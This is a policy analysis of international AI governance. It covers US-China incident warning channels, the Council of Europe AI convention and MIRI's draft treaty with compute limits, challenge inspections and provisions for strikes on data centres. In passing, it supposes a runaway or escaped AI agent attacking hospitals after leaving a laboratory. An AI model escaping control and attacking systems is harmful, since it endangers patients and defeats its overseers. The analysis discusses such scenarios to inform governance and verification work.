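Xiao's conditions concern the political climate. Governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before talks, and researchers should be able to take part without fear that it will make later travel harder. Washington has not met the first condition. According to AsiaOne, the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions on the Monday before the Shenzhen summit. The presidents met anyway, but a meeting of technical staff is much easier to cancel.

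China's official position is that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. At a briefing on 28 September, a reporter suggested that the new arrangement was closer to the narrow American approach, limited to safety and warnings, than to the broader one China had favoured. Sputnik reported that the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated the position on the UN and said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States directly.

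### The case against treating the dialogue as arms control

In the dialogue MacCarthy and Schonander propose, American and Chinese specialists would share what they know about testing models and reducing risks, and each government would then decide for itself what to adopt. They call this "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that the dialogue should not be a negotiation like arms control, in which each side accepts limits because the other does. It would not cover export controls, limits on China's open models or Chinese access to American ones.

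The main example is the 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Each president already thought human control was a good idea, so neither made it conditional on the other's behaviour, and the diplomats had to negotiate only when and how to announce it.

Others propose more ambitious agreements. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines in areas such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines should wait until the two sides have restored a minimum of trust.

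This is sound advice for the first meetings. It also has an advantage that MacCarthy and Schonander do not discuss, which is that neither side can accuse the other of breaking a promise if neither has made one. But a warning system cannot run entirely on parallel decisions. The two governments have to agree on contact points, a form and which events count, and those are negotiated terms even if they limit nobody's AI. MacCarthy and Schonander come close to accepting this when they suggest that the two sides commit to getting in touch outside the timetable if something urgent happens.

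Talks in which specialists compare testing methods also give neither government anywhere to bring a complaint that the other has done something wrong.

### How earlier hotlines performed

The United States and China already have emergency lines, but these have failed in several crises. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. China left the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two defence ministries, dormant without formally suspending it during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Even when that link works, a caller has to give 48 hours' notice.

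Elmgren and Koh conclude that civilian agencies should run the AI channel, because political crises tend to disrupt military contacts first. Their examples only partly support this. The line that nobody answered in 1999 and 2001 connects the countries' political leaders, so civilian control did not ensure an answer. They also want officials to exchange routine messages, which would keep staff in practice and show whether the line works before an emergency. But a government could cancel routine meetings to show its anger.

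An AI accident may still give China or the United States a stronger reason to answer a crisis call than China had in 1999, when answering would not have undone the damage to its embassy in Belgrade. If a runaway AI agent is attacking a country's hospitals, that country's government needs the other side's technical information during the attack, and refusing the call would hurt its own citizens. The incentive is weaker if the damage is over when the call comes, or if leaders believe the attack was deliberate.

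Washington and Moscow have had more success with notices. Under a 1988 agreement, they notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, through their nuclear risk reduction centres. The duty is binding, a launch is easy to define, and each side has satellites that can detect an unannounced one, so a state that gave no notice would be found out and might cause alarm. No binding duty covers an AI accident inside a laboratory, which is also hard to define and which satellites cannot detect.

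### Silence, false notices and leaks

A private channel could in principle spare the US and China a public dispute. One government could use it to explain a laboratory accident that might look like an attack before anyone made the accident public. Whether this works depends on how each government behaves when telling the truth is against its interests.

A government can keep quiet about an accident even if a voluntary channel exists. It has good reason to send a warning if the damage is about to cross the border and the other side will notice anyway, but much less if the accident stayed inside a laboratory and disclosing it would reveal how advanced or how careless that laboratory was. A government may also not know about the accident. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that neither country has a well-developed system for collecting incident reports at home, so an American official could stay silent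 because the company never mentioned it.

The obvious remedy is to make notification compulsory, as it is for missile launches. A government that suspected another of hiding an accident would then have grounds for a complaint, because failing to report one would break a rule. But it would have to prove that the accident had happened, and it would face the same problem of access that accusers faced over biological weapons.

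Governments are harder to deter from sending false notices than from failing to report incidents. A government that had launched a cyberattack could describe it as a malfunction, and the other side could not inspect the laboratory where the fault had supposedly occurred. Xiao worries about the opposite case, in which a government mistakes an accident for an attack and retaliates. A notice would help only if the recipient believed it, and an attacker would also claim that the incident was an accident.

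Practical details could make a notice more believable. If the sender supplies the addresses the agent is using, the credentials it has stolen and a way to shut it down, the recipient can test them on its own networks within hours. An attacker would be reluctant to reveal how to stop its own attack. A standard form could include fields for this information, though the recipient still could not tell from it whether the sender had fully explained the cause.

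A leak could do the most lasting damage, because a notice may amount to a written admission. China could use an American message about an escaped agent to argue that American laboratories are unsafe, and the United States could do the same with a Chinese message. Confidentiality is not among the seven principles Elmgren and Koh list for their channel. The main deterrents to leaking would be the fear of losing future warnings and the other side's ability to publish notices in return. These work best when both sides have sent notices, which is another reason to take Cai's demand for reciprocity seriously. They would not restrain an official who leaked on their own initiative, or a government that had already decided to abandon the channel.

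Public accusations have continued. Xiao mentions that a Chinese state database of software flaws reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. In the 20 November interview in which he praised the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent also said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. There is no sign that a warning channel was operating yet, so these cases do not show that one failed. Even a working channel would probably not have accepted them, because Elmgren and Koh would send clearly hostile acts by a state to "other mechanisms", and the two governments have not yet agreed on any for AI.

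## Complaint and inspection clauses in draft AI agreements

The United States and China have no agreed forum for complaints about AI, and the first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would not give them one. It leaves governments to settle disputes however they can and exempts national defence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, has drafted a far more ambitious treaty that provides for inspectors, short deadlines and, as a last resort, military strikes.

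### A human rights treaty that leaves out defence

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The parties promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 29, a single sentence, requires parties that disagree to "seek a settlement of the dispute through negotiation" or by any other peaceful means they choose. They may take the matter to the Conference of the Parties, where every party has a seat. But according to the Council's official commentary, the *Explanatory Report* (2024), both sides must consent to this, and the Conference can only offer advice.

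An accuser has fewer rights under the AI convention than under the BWC. Any BWC member can call a formal consultative meeting, but a single party to the AI convention cannot force the Conference to meet. The convention sets no deadline for answering a complaint and provides no inspectors. Instead, each party must have an independent domestic body oversee compliance, and must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. These reports are compulsory, unlike BWC declarations, but nobody has the power to check them on site.

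The exemptions narrow the convention further. It does not cover matters of national defence. A party need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies, a government can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures".

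The convention would cover few of the recent accusations over AI. The claim about drones in Libya concerns defence, which it excludes. The charge that Moonshot copied Anthropic's Fable is a commercial dispute with little connection to human rights, and China took no part in negotiating the convention. The convention might cover an AI agent that escaped during testing and attacked hospitals, since the research exemption ends where testing threatens people's rights. But the government responsible could reply that the laboratory was doing national security work, and the convention names nobody to decide whether that is true.

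Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for companies and national security to limit the convention's effect, but also explains that negotiators accepted them so that many states could join. European negotiators wanted wide participation, and American ones did not want to commit to rules before Congress had acted. The defence exemption also follows the Council of Europe's statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. The convention is mainly a promise by governments about how they will protect people at home, so it would be unfair to judge it as an arms control treaty.

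### What MIRI's draft would forbid

MIRI's treaty exists in two versions. One, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. The drafters acknowledge that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that their numbers are guesses.

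The draft bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need advance approval from a new International Superintelligence Agency, and smaller ones need none. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be at a site that its government has declared and the agency monitors.

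These limits are very strict. The other version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), includes an estimate that DeepSeek used about four times the permitted maximum to train its R1 model. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that no government is ready to sign such an agreement. The complaint procedure is still worth examining because a treaty with looser limits would need one too.

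The most useful departure from the BWC in MIRI's draft is that an accuser would only have to prove how much computing took place, whereas the BWC requires an accuser to show what a stock of germs is for. The draft counts any unauthorised development that exceeds the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The drawback is that a hospital group that trained an oversized diagnostic model without permission would be in the same legal position as a secret weapons laboratory. The agency's council can grant exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other safe uses, but only by a two-thirds vote.

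### From a suspicion to an inspection

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a government with a concern would notify the accused government and send copies to the agency's director-general and Executive Council. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to clarify the matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a reply, which Scher and colleagues shortened because AI changes so quickly. An accuser unsatisfied with the answer could ask the Council to help resolve the dispute or request a challenge inspection. It could also request an inspection without asking questions first.

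Article X of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would allow evidence of violations to come from government intelligence or whistleblowers. Governments would confidentially share what they learned from satellites, intercepted signals and other sources. Employees, suppliers and researchers could report violations anonymously. Members would have to protect them from retaliation, treat any confidentiality agreement that barred them from reporting as void, and offer them asylum.

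Both sources would help with problems that arose in earlier disputes. The side that flew the drones in Libya held nearly all the decisive records, and an engineer who had worked with them could have described what they contained. In the distillation dispute, American agencies could have shown an outside body the evidence they would not publish. But a government can choose which intelligence to share, and testimony can be false, as the captured airmen's confessions were in 1952. The draft requires "credible information" before an inspection but does not define the term, much as the BWC calls for evidence without setting a standard.

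The agency's own analysts could also bring a suspicion to the Council, in which case no government would have to make the accusation. The Council's fifteen members would be the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected governments. No member would have a veto, and a majority would have to approve each inspection.

The accused state would then have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This would make it hard to remove racks of chips, but a technician could still delete a log in minutes without leaving the building. Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on data that the agency had collected before the complaint.

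Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. A government would find it harder to dismiss a report by people it had accepted, but an accused government could delay an inspection by rejecting one name after another. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors to prevent this, but the draft does not provide for cases in which the two sides still cannot agree. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the head of the OPCW chooses the team.

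Under the draft, each party would have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year, unless a majority of the Council changed the limit. The cap protects countries from harassment, but it could also shield a country that was cheating if friendly governments used up the year's inspections on harmless sites, though they would need the support of a Council majority. The draft has no penalty for frivolous requests, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention at least requires its council to consider whether an accuser abused the procedure.

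After the visit, the inspectors would report to the Council, whose member governments would decide by majority whether the accused had broken the treaty. The draft does not stop the accuser or the accused from voting. Mexico's "judge and jury" objection to Russia's proposed commission would apply here too. If the Council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions.

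### Permission to strike

Protective actions include computer sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on data centres. A party may take them without the Council's approval when there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is building superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, it should first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change a government. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and the other parties promise not to retaliate if the action was measured.

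The weakness is that the attacker judges its own evidence. Putin cited alleged biological weapons work to justify invading Ukraine. The ban on annexation would have counted against that invasion, but a government that believed its own accusation could have argued that a similar clause allowed a missile strike on the germ collection in Odesa. Before the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, UN inspectors working in the country had found no stocks of banned weapons, but the United States preferred its own intelligence, which was wrong.

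States outside the treaty would be even worse off, because the draft allows attacks on them but lets only parties use the dispute procedure. A non-member could therefore be attacked over an accusation it had no formal chance to answer.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments would act in self-defence whether or not a treaty mentioned it. In their view, an explicit clause deters cheating and lets the drafters limit the use of force. They chose deadlines of hours and days partly in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before attacking. Their position is coherent if one hidden project could kill everybody, since waiting for proof might then be fatal. But a false alarm under this treaty could lead to the bombing of a data centre, which is far worse than the effects of Russia's complaint under the BWC, which took up other governments' time and blocked some useful work.

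### The version led by Washington and Beijing

The version by Scher and colleagues keeps the deadlines, the 24-hour access and the limit of 20 inspections, but changes who is in charge.

| | Online draft | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | Fifteen governments | The United States and China at first, with others added later if appropriate |
| Approval of an inspection | Majority | Consensus |
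| Who inspects | Officials of the new agency | Inspectors approved by both sides, with a technical body coordinating |
| Who receives the information | The agency, which keeps it confidential | The technical body, which passes all of it to the United States and China |

Under the consensus rule, China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory or an ally's. The challenge inspection is supposedly modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority stops it. Scher and colleagues have reversed this by letting a single government on the Council stop an inspection.

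The stated justification for the arrangement is that the United States and China are so powerful that no agreement on AI would work without them. Each would also run its own verification programme, because neither is likely to trust anyone else's. If China blocked a visit to a suspicious site, the United States could treat the refusal as evidence of cheating and act on its own intelligence. That may deter the two countries from cheating each other, but it does not help a smaller country that suspects one of them.

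The technical body must not withhold anything relevant to compliance from either government, which could also discourage those best placed to help. A Japanese agency or a Chinese engineer with evidence against China would know that China would receive it. The report also requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities, which conflicts, at least on paper, with its duty to share information.

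### What inspectors could measure

Some facts about AI development are fairly easy to check because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Governments would give the agency a register of the chips in large clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors could compare the register with the machines in the building. They could also seal or film equipment, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

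Measurements of power, heat and network traffic could show roughly what the chips were doing. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables at a site that was only supposed to answer users' questions. They could also rerun one of the operator's declared jobs on the agency's own machines and check whether the results matched.

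Under the draft, the developer of a permitted training run above 10²² operations would hand over its training code and let agency staff examine the data under supervision. If a Chinese company had trained a model within that range on millions of answers from Claude, the staff might well have noticed. The draft does not forbid this practice, known as distillation, but this access would give investigators the evidence that outsiders lacked in 2026.

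The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them, the most allowed at an unmonitored site, would need about two years at full speed to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 1,600 would need just over a week, or about two weeks at half speed, a more realistic rate. If the accuser used the full question procedure, it would wait five days for an answer, then for the Council's vote, then up to another day for access. Inspectors might arrive in time to stop such a run, but if the accuser noticed the cluster even a week late, the inspectors would probably find the training finished and the model copied elsewhere.

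### What they could not easily establish

Inspectors would find it much harder to judge what a model can do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with a problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Experts on both sides could accept such a reading. No comparable instrument can detect a dangerous ability in a neural network. Researchers can test a model, but if they find no such ability, that may only mean they asked the wrong questions. Methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet reliable enough to convince everyone.

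The number of training operations is only a rough measure of a model's ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had earlier required 27 times as many. MIRI therefore also wants to restrict research on better training methods. This research would be harder to police than the chips, because a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers would leave little for an inspector to find.

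MIRI's presumption about oversized training runs removes the question of intent only for those runs, not for a lawful model that somebody uses to attack a power grid or design a pathogen. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is misusing an existing one. AI companies already watch for dangerous requests, but an inspector checking their work would have to read customers' conversations or trust the companies' summaries. Even then, as in the distillation dispute, the same request can come from a researcher or an attacker.

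Military and intelligence data centres are another difficulty, because many exceed the 16-chip limit for reasons unrelated to building new models, and governments will not want foreigners inside. Scher and colleagues would allow more remote monitoring and less physical access at such sites. That is probably unavoidable, but it makes these sites an obvious place for a cheating government to hide a training run. Even a government that is complying would have an obvious reason to refuse a visit.

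### What the record of past treaties suggests

Most of these procedures begin with an accusation or leave room for one. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari suggest a different starting point. They used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

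In 95% of treaties between two countries, the members inspect each other. For example, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Treaties with many members use inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-country treaties. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as continuously running cameras and sensors, eight or nine times as often as inspectors sent by other members.

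The two versions of MIRI's treaty fit this pattern quite well. The online draft has many members and its own agency, while the 2025 report has two leading powers checking on each other. But the online draft also forbids members to interfere with one another's satellites and other means of surveillance. All ten such clauses in the Uppsala database are in two-country treaties, so one that bound every member of a larger treaty would be new.

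These figures show what treaties contain, not how well they worked, so a treaty that nobody ever enforced counts as much as one whose inspectors uncovered a secret programme. Even among treaties with many members, slightly fewer than half provide for institutional inspectors. The findings are therefore good evidence that such inspectors are politically possible, but weaker evidence that they would settle a dispute over AI.

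Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate whose global monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and traffic to cloud services, along with readings that operators supplied voluntarily. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger an inspection. Governments could still request inspections, but the system would not depend on those requests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor this design because, they argue, states do not demand challenge inspections when a suspected violator has a powerful protector.

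That is only part of the explanation, since no state has requested a challenge inspection, even of a suspect without such a protector. An automatic trigger would also reduce the fear of retaliation, because no government would have to make the accusation itself.

It would also produce questions that could be settled, unlike Russia's questions about Ukraine. If a data centre's power use doubled in August, the operator could explain why, and an engineer could check the explanation against the equipment and the records.

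### False alarms and disputed limits

How well this works depends on how often ordinary activity looks suspicious. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to later work, but an invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose the agency assesses 1,000 data centres every month, or 12,000 assessments a year. If one normal month in a hundred looks suspicious, the system will raise about 120 false alarms a year. If two data centres break the rules that year and the system catches both, only about one alarm in sixty will be genuine.

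A country with 400 of these data centres would have about 48 false alarms a year, more than twice the number of challenge inspections that MIRI's draft allows. The agency could make the system less sensitive. If that cut the false alarm rate to one in a thousand, the whole world would have about twelve false alarms a year, which is manageable. But the system would also miss more violations, particularly by operators who had studied it.

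Undeclared sites are harder still, because the agency has no sensors there and would have to rely on outside signs such as electricity use. The chips in a hidden cluster of 1,600 H100s would draw a little over one megawatt, and an alarm set low enough to catch them would also go off for many factories and large hospitals. Whistleblowers and foreign intelligence would remain the most likely ways to find such a site, so a treaty would still have to rely partly on accusations.

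The agency could deal with most alarms without a visit. It could ask the operator for an explanation, then rerun a sample of the declared work, and send inspectors only if the results did not match. Confidentiality would matter at this stage because a rival government could present an unchecked alarm that became public as an international body's finding. The monitoring system would then have produced the kind of accusation it was meant to replace. A hostile state might also tamper with the sensors to trigger a false alarm for this purpose.

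Governments would also argue over where to set the limits. A country with less efficient chips uses more electricity for the same amount of computing, so an alarm based on power use would go off there more often. If the agency published the limits, a cheat could stay just below them, for instance by slowing a training run or splitting it between sites. If the agency kept the limits secret, an accused government could reasonably ask how it was supposed to comply.

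MIRI's online draft lets the director-general change certain limits immediately when delay would be dangerous. The change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Speed is sensible because the technology changes every few months, but any government whose data centre failed a test the following week would claim that the director-general had changed the rules to catch it. Applying a new limit only to computing that began after the announcement would remove most of the grievance, but it would also exempt a run already under way.

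An alarm is still less political than an accusation, because the agency can set the rules for it before knowing which country will trigger it. However, an alarm cannot force a government to admit inspectors. If the host government refuses, or if the evidence comes from a defector rather than a sensor, other governments will have to take a position, and the outcome may depend on their votes.

### The vote of November 2022 under three rules

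When the Security Council voted on Russia's complaint, two members voted in favour, three voted against and ten abstained. If a council of fifteen governments split the same way on whether to send inspectors, the outcome would depend on the voting rule.

Under the Security Council's rule, an inquiry needs nine votes in favour and no veto. Under MIRI's online draft, it needs a majority of the Executive Council, which is eight votes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members vote to stop it, which would take twelve votes on a council of fifteen.

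| Rule | Result with the 2022 votes | A false complaint | A true complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine votes in favour and no veto | Fails, seven votes short | Usually fails, but no inspector refutes it | Fails if a permanent member is the accused or protects it |
| Eight votes to approve | Fails, six votes short | Fails unless the accuser has many friends | Succeeds only if eight governments openly support it |
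| Twelve votes to stop | The inspection goes ahead, with only three votes against | Leads to an inspection, which may refute it | Goes ahead even if the accuser has few friends |

Governments might have voted differently under each rule. In 2022 the ten elected members could defeat the draft by abstaining, without openly siding with either Russia or the United States. Abstaining would also have defeated it under the majority rule. But under the rule that requires votes to stop an inspection, every abstention would have helped Russia. Ireland, Norway and Albania, which had all dismissed Russia's evidence, would have had a strong reason to vote no.

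Even so, they would probably have failed to stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the accuser nor the accused may vote on whether to stop an inquiry. Excluding Russia and the United States would have left thirteen members. China supported the inquiry, so all of the other twelve would have had to vote to stop it, including Gabon, which had asked for an impartial inquiry a few days earlier.

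Changed votes would have made less difference under the majority rule. Even with the support of Gabon, Ghana and Kenya, Russia would have had only five of the eight votes needed for a majority of all fifteen members. For changes to its technical limits, however, MIRI's draft counts only the members present and voting. If the same method applied to inspections, two more votes in favour would have allowed four of the fifteen governments to send inspectors to Ukraine.

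The rule might also have changed what Russia did. Russia knew its draft would fail, and it could go on complaining about the refusal for years. A request that was almost certain to succeed would have been riskier, because inspectors might have reported that the laboratories were doing ordinary public health work. That may be one reason Russia has not requested a challenge inspection in Ukraine under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

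The rule that favours inspection is better when the complaint is true. A small country with good evidence against a powerful one would struggle to find eight governments willing to offend that power in public, and it would be even harder to find nine and avoid a veto. It could more easily count on a few governments to abstain. But the rule does not guarantee that anyone will use it.

Bad-faith inspections would do more harm in AI than in the Ukrainian case. Inspectors at a leading AI company might see a model worth billions or work out how its engineers trained it, while they may learn little of commercial value at a public health laboratory. A government could make a false complaint just to get its experts into the building. Using inspectors from a neutral agency and limiting what they could copy would each reduce this danger.

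It would also help to limit each government to one or two inspection requests a year under the rule that favours inspections, and to require a majority vote for any more. An honest accuser with a specific site in mind would seldom need a third inspection. The limit would be hard to negotiate, because the countries with the most data centres would receive most of the inspections.
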